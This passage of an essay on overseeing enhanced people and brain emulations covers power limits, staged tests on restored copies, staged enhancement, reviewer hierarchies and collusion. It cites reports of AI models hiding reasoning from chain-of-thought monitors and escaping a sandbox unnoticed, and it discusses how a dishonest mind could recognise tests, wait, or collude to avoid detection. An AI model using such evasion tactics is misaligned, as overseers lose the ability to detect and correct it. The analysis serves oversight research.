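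Limits also protect better than reviews against candidates who are good at passing reviews. Suppose one candidate in ten is untrustworthy, and an untrustworthy director with full power would do 100 units of harm. Without a review or a limit, the expected harm per appointment is 10 units. The review in the earlier calculation reduces this to 3.4 if untrustworthy candidates pass 30% of the time, but only to 9.9 if they pass 94% of the time. A limit that caps the harm any director can do at 10 units reduces the expected harm to 1, whatever the pass rate.

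If the limit also removed nine tenths of the good that honest directors could do, the overseers might reasonably decide against it. They should start with powers that help a dishonest director a great deal and an honest one very little:

- **Money:** She can have a large research budget, but somebody outside the laboratory approves any payment to a reviewer or to a company she controls.
- **Access:** She can use the scientific data, but she can't read the overseers' files on her or delete the laboratory's records.
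- **Authority:** She can decide which experiments to run, but she can't choose her reviewers or dismiss the deputy who has the power to stop her.

An honest director may find these rules irritating, but she can do nearly all of her work under them. The influence of the work itself is harder to limit. If other people build a machine to her design without understanding it, the machine may give her power beyond what her contract grants. Neither a spending cap nor a second signature would prevent this.

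Every limit also depends on people continuing to enforce it. A director who can't break a rule may persuade the overseers to relax it, and after ten years of good behaviour they will probably want to. The overseers could decide at the start what evidence would justify giving her more power, and refuse to count good behaviour that a patient, dishonest person would also have shown. They could also require agreement from several bodies that she doesn't advise, so that persuading one wouldn't be enough.

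These limits also face a moral objection. In *Superintelligence 14 motivation selection methods*, an online discussion of Bostrom's book, one participant says that forcing an unwilling mind to serve others is like slavery. Ordinary limits on a director's job are far from that, because most employers impose some and she is free to resign. An emulation is in a very different position if its operators control the computer it runs on and won't let it leave. In that case, the limits that protect overseers most reliably could also do the greatest wrong to an honest emulation.

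## What overseers can inspect, test and stage under each kind of enhancement

Operators who can confine an emulation completely can test it in ways that are impossible with an ordinary person. They can save it, offer it a bribe, then restore the saved version and offer a larger bribe, and the restored version won't know about the first offer. The parents and employers of a genetically enhanced person cannot run tests like this.

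| What overseers can do | Genetic enhancement | Brain implant | Emulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a test without the subject remembering it | No | No | Yes |
| Record brain activity | Only from outside the skull, with her cooperation | Near the electrodes | Throughout the simulated brain |
| Undo the enhancement | No | Perhaps, by switching the implant off | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |

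### Twenty years of childhood

Overseers of genetically enhanced people can watch them grow up, but this takes about twenty years per generation. If a project waited to see how each generation turned out before enhancing the next one further, ten generations would take about two centuries.

Beren adds that the results for one person don't carry over to the next. Developers can copy a trustworthy AI exactly, but overseers would have to judge each enhanced person separately. He suspects that even clones raised in similar homes would differ. Reading a person's genome wouldn't help much, because nobody knows in enough detail how genetic differences shape character.

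The childhood record has one advantage over an interview. Even a very clever seven-year-old is unlikely to be preparing for a job review at thirty-five, and she didn't choose the teachers, siblings and neighbours who knew her then. Even if she explains an old incident away as an adult, she can't change what they saw. This advantage would shrink if parents knew a panel would one day read the file, because they would coach their children. It would also be unfair to hold a childhood lie against someone for thirty years.

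An enhanced person's rights rule out most deliberate tests. Overseers may not fake a death in the family to see how a child copes. An adult can refuse any examination, although she may lose a job for refusing.

### Reading a brain

Overseers could try to detect lies with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Ganis and colleagues found in 2011 that this could work in the laboratory, but that it became much less accurate when people used simple countermeasures. Such tests compare the brain's response to something that matters to the person, such as a date she is pretending not to recognise, with its response to neutral items. If she secretly gives the neutral items a meaning, the difference shrinks. An enhanced person could presumably learn this trick at least as easily as an ordinary volunteer.

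Implants give a sharper signal because the electrodes are inside the skull. In 2025, researchers at Stanford University decoded words that paralysed volunteers with implants were only imagining saying. The volunteers wanted the decoder to work and helped to train it. The electrodes were in an area that controls movement, including the movements of speech, so they picked up the words but not the reasons behind them.

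Beren thinks such methods are extremely unlikely to detect scheming. He also points out that a person always knows when she is wearing electrodes or lying in a scanner, so she knows when to be careful. Someone with a permanent implant might stop thinking about it, but she would still know it was there.

None of this work detects motives. A motive is a tendency to choose in a certain way across many situations, most of which have not come up yet. A director who wants sole control of her laboratory may go for weeks without thinking about it, and a scan during those weeks would not detect this desire. Even a perfect decoder or lie detector would not reveal the motive if she had deceived herself about it.

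Implants may allow a different kind of test: if an implant can be switched off safely, overseers could then ask the person to review decisions she made while it was on. She would remember at least some of her reasons and might be alarmed by them. But she might no longer be able to follow them, or might defend them because they were hers.

### Testing copies

Operators could record everything that happens in an emulated brain. Turchin argues that an emulated person couldn't hide its thoughts, because they would take the form of an internal dialogue that operators could read. But people often plan a route or notice an opportunity without putting it into words. An emulation that knew operators were reading its thoughts could also practise thinking in sentences they would approve of. And even with full recordings, operators would first have to understand the brain well enough to find the words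 in the activity of billions of simulated neurons.

Operators could learn more from what copies do. Shulman (2010) points out in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that all copies of a saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, so operators could put some copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations, inspect their software, and then employ other copies from the same saved state. Salamon likewise suggests repeatedly restarting somebody from the beginning to test them, then using them only in carefully defined roles.

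A restored copy also loses the feedback that helped the abler students in the number-guessing game. The overseers remember every test, so only they improve with practice.

The operators could use this to look for tailored motives. Suppose they tell one copy that the panel values caution and another that it values speed. If the first copy says she worries about ambition and the second says she worries about delay, the operators know that the candidate adjusts her reasons to her audience. Honest candidates do this too, so the operators should give more weight to conduct. They could let each copy believe that nobody is checking the accounts and see whether it takes any money.

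Repetition makes such a test powerful. If an emulation would steal in 1% of situations like this, the chance of seeing no theft in 1,000 trials would be about 1 in 23,000. If none of the 1,000 copies stole, the operators could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.3%. They would have to vary the details between trials, because the same program might make the same choice every time if the trials were identical.

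The result applies only to situations that seem the same to the emulation. A clever emulation would know that operators run such tests. If it faced 1,000 staged opportunities for every real one and couldn't tell them apart, it should assume that any given opportunity was staged, and even a dishonest one would leave the money alone. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns operators not to extrapolate from these tests to situations where the emulation has less reason to suspect a simulation. But the suspicion is useful, because it would make a dishonest emulation behave well in real situations that look staged. The emulation would be most dangerous when it had an opportunity too large or detailed for anyone to have faked.

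Test results also go out of date, since the emulation keeps changing after the operators have tested it. Shulman proposes deleting each working copy after a limited time, with its consent, and replacing it with a fresh copy from the tested state. This suits short tasks, but an emulation directing a laboratory couldn't do the job if it lost its memories every week. The operators could save a new version whenever it learned something important, but they would have to test that version as well.

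### What the tests would do to an emulation

The philosophers Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, describe what thorough testing might be like for an emulation. In their story, set in 2080, a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Its staff repeatedly deceive her into thinking that she has escaped into the real world and has a chance to copy herself or exterminate her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They regularly erase her memory even when she behaves well, to keep her from making subversive plans.

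OpenMind's methods make Emma feel fear or stress when she has unwelcome thoughts. The staff put her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether her goals survive, and give her an aversion to reflecting on her own values. This stage lasts about ten million years for her and just under two years for the staff. They then give groups of copies apparent opportunities to collude or to overthrow humanity, which adds ten billion years of experience in total.

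By the time OpenMind releases Emma, there is well-established evidence that she is conscious, and her mental abilities match or exceed those of a normal adult. Bradley and Saad argue that what OpenMind did to her would be grossly wrong to do to a human. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds, and that developers should wait until the ethical problems are resolved. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or recommend building unaligned minds instead.

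Emma's story combines many wrongs in one life, and Bradley and Saad say it isn't a prediction of how a typical emulation would fare. Real operators could leave out the bereavements and the induced fear. But even one staged theft followed by a reset involves deceiving someone and erasing part of her experience, and the test loses most of its value without the deception and the erasure.

Consent might reduce the wrong. Bostrom suggests using volunteers who can withdraw at any time, giving them comfortable surroundings, and storing those who withdraw so that they can run again later under much better conditions. Turchin would choose a person who is "copy-positive" and accepts in advance that operators will often reboot the copies. Shulman expects that some people would accept this sincerely. A person may regard being replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night of drinking,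 if what matters to her is that someone with her memories and character carries on.

However, an emulation can't easily use a right to withdraw if operators erase the memories that would give it a reason to. It would also have to trust that the exit was real, even though those operators had staged false escapes. If it later found out how they had treated its copies, it might turn against them for reasons that most people would consider fair.

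Choosing people who don't mind deletion makes testing more acceptable, but those people might also be more reckless with power. Shulman uses the term superorganism for a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He imagines one that could destroy a rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its members when the rival struck back. Ordinary people would be horrified by such losses, but the superorganism could replace its dead from saved copies.

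Salamon acknowledges that moral objections might prevent this kind of testing. Bostrom worries that if the objections only slowed testing, emulations might reach dangerous levels of intelligence before anyone had tested their goals properly, or less scrupulous teams might take the lead.

### Whether AI is easier to monitor than people

Beren argues that enhanced people would be harder to align than AI systems, mostly because developers have much more access to an AI. They can pause it, restore an earlier version, edit it and control what it learns from. They can also read its chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. If future systems stop reasoning in words, he expects researchers to be able to decode their internal states instead.

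His comparison is strongest for genetically enhanced people. Operators could pause, restore and edit an emulation, as developers can with an AI, although they would probably understand its workings less well.

Overseers can now rely less on reading an AI's thoughts. In its *Technical primer* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

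凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best model tested earlier managed problems of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a specified topic out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

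In another test, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

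OpenAI's researchers expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), they found that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Training by trial and error, or on text written by other models, can make a model better at controlling what it writes. The researchers call both abilities imperfect measures of monitorability.

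These results narrow the gap that Beren describes but don't close it, because AI developers can still run thousands of sandbox tests on the same model, which nobody can do with a person. The results are more damaging to Turchin's claim that an emulation couldn't hide its thoughts. Written reasoning is the nearest thing an AI has to an internal dialogue, and more capable models depend on it less and control it better. Human thought may not follow the same pattern, but it would be risky to assume that a more intelligent emulation would keep thinking in readable sentences.

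### Changing one thing at a time

Overseers can make better use of their evidence about a mind by never changing its intelligence and its power together. Suppose an emulation has worked honestly as an adviser for two years. If its operators promote it to director and edit its brain in the same week, their evidence comes from a somewhat different mind. If they only promote it, the evidence is still about the same mind, though they don't know how it will behave with power.

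The same reasoning applies to the next enhancement. An ordinary brain copes well with ageing and small injuries because evolution exposed brains to both, but it may not cope with edits that could never happen in nature. The overseers should therefore remove the director from her post before enhancing her again, test her at the new level while she has little power, and only then reinstate her. This is expensive, and she may not want to step down. If nobody else can run the laboratory by then, the overseers will be tempted to enhance her while she is still in charge.

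With genetic enhancement, overseers can't raise a child's intelligence in stages after conception, but it will have stopped growing by her mid-twenties, and they could then spend some years getting to know her before giving her much power. With an implant, doctors could activate a few connections at a time. Emulations are the easiest to enhance in stages and also the easiest to enhance too fast, because an operator can multiply an emulation's speed by changing a setting.

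Staging protects mainly against changes that the mind doesn't know about or doesn't hide, such as an edit that makes it colder or more reckless. It does little against someone who was dishonest from the start and is willing to wait.

### Overseers one step behind

Even when testing is done at a fixed level, somebody has to judge the results. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes using reviewers who are only slightly less intelligent than the minds they review. He imagines a project staffed by well-motivated emulations. The project tries each new enhancement on a few of them, and a panel of others who haven't had it studies the effects. If the panel is satisfied, the rest receive it too. If the enhancement has corrupted the first group, its members get no more enhancements and take no part in important decisions. Because they are few, they should find it hard to seize control.

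This limits the gap in intelligence, since no panel has to judge a mind far above its own. But Bostrom points out that the panel can check its tests only on minds like those it already knows, and must then apply them to minds outside that range. The panel can reduce this problem by taking small steps and testing for a long time, but it then falls behind any competitor who doesn't.

Small errors also add up over many steps. Suppose a trustworthy group has a 95% chance of remaining trustworthy after each enhancement and its review, for example because one enhancement in ten corrupts the group and the panel catches about half of those. If the steps are independent, the group has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of still being trustworthy after ten enhancements.

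| Chance that one step preserves trustworthiness | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 90% |

If a panel became useless and caught nothing, the example would move from the second row to the first.

Taking smaller steps helps only if the risk per step falls faster than the step size, perhaps because reviewers understand a mind nearly equal to their own much better. If halving the size of each step only halves the risk, the project needs twenty steps, each with a 97.5% chance of success, and the chance that all of them succeed is again about 60%. If halving the size cuts the risk to a quarter, that chance rises to about 78%.

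The steps may also not be independent. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of going safely, the chance that all ten do could be anywhere from 50%, if no two steps would fail in the same case, to 95%, if all would fail in the same cases. A project that uses the same method each time might be nearer the upper figure, because a method that is safe once is more likely to be safe again. Nobody knows the real probability for even one step, so these figures only show how reliable each step would need to be.

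A mistake at one step can also spoil later reviews. If a corrupted group passes at the fourth step, its members will sit on the panel for the fifth. Bostrom would therefore keep some of the original, unenhanced members on the panel for many steps. They are less likely to be corrupt, but by the tenth step they are ten steps behind. A project could use both enhanced and unenhanced reviewers and let either group stop an enhancement, though this would produce more false alarms.

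Bostrom also describes a permanent hierarchy in which each layer of supervisors has half as many members as the layer it watches. 1,024 workers would have 512 supervisors, who would have 256 supervisors of their own, and so on down to one. That makes 1,023 supervisors, so supervision roughly doubles the number of minds needed. Each supervisor could see everything its subordinates did, stay hidden from them, and pause them or return them to an earlier state. Bostrom thinks these advantages might keep the arrangement stable even if each layer was somewhat less intelligent than the one it supervised. A few ordinary humans would be at the top. He compares them to a demented king reigning over a capable people, and admits that the arrangement sounds like a horrible labour camp.

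He leaves open how far down each supervisor would have to look. A corrupt layer can send false reports upwards if supervisors check only the layer directly below them, but if they check every layer, they again have to judge minds far more intelligent than their own.

### Shared mistakes and collusion

Enhanced people could also review one another as equals. AI developers already do something similar. According to AISI, they typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. Several equally able reviewers seem very reliable if their mistakes are unrelated. If each of three reviewers catches a dangerous plan 80% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three will miss the plan about 10% of the time, and adding a hundred more reviewers with the same blind spot would hardly change that.

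Copies of one emulation would share nearly all their blind spots. People enhanced at the same clinic, taught at the same school and employed by the same project would share some of them. A panel would do better with reviewers from different backgrounds, even if a few were less able.

Reviewers might also see the danger and keep quiet. Suppose a dishonest plan fails if any one of five reviewers reports it, and each has a 30% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, all five stay silent about 17% of the time. If they are fresh copies of one person in the same situation, they will probably all make the same choice, in which case the plan survives 70% of the time. They wouldn't need to discuss it, because each could predict the others by asking what it would do itself.

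Shulman suggests that, because of this similarity, a government that trusted one saved emulation could staff its whole police force with copies of it and replace them before their loyalties drifted. He observes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or a permanent dictatorship equally well. For rivals who don't trust each other, he proposes inspection teams that include copies from every side. Each member could raise the alarm independently, and all messages would be short and public so that they couldn't hide coded messages. After an inspection, the operators would return the team to its saved state so that its members couldn't use what they had learned.

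Overseers can't impose such conditions on enhanced people with bodies, who can meet privately and who remember what they see. Overseers could reward anyone who reports a colleague, but then they would have to decide whether an accusation was true or just an attempt to remove a rival. They could reduce this problem by asking for evidence that an ordinary person can check. If a reviewer says the director is diverting money, an accountant can look at the bank records. If the reviewer says the director's design has a hidden flaw, she may be able to suggest an experiment that exposes it. But if the flaw appears only in real use, the overseers will have to decide whether to believe the reviewer or the director without being able to follow the reasoning of either.
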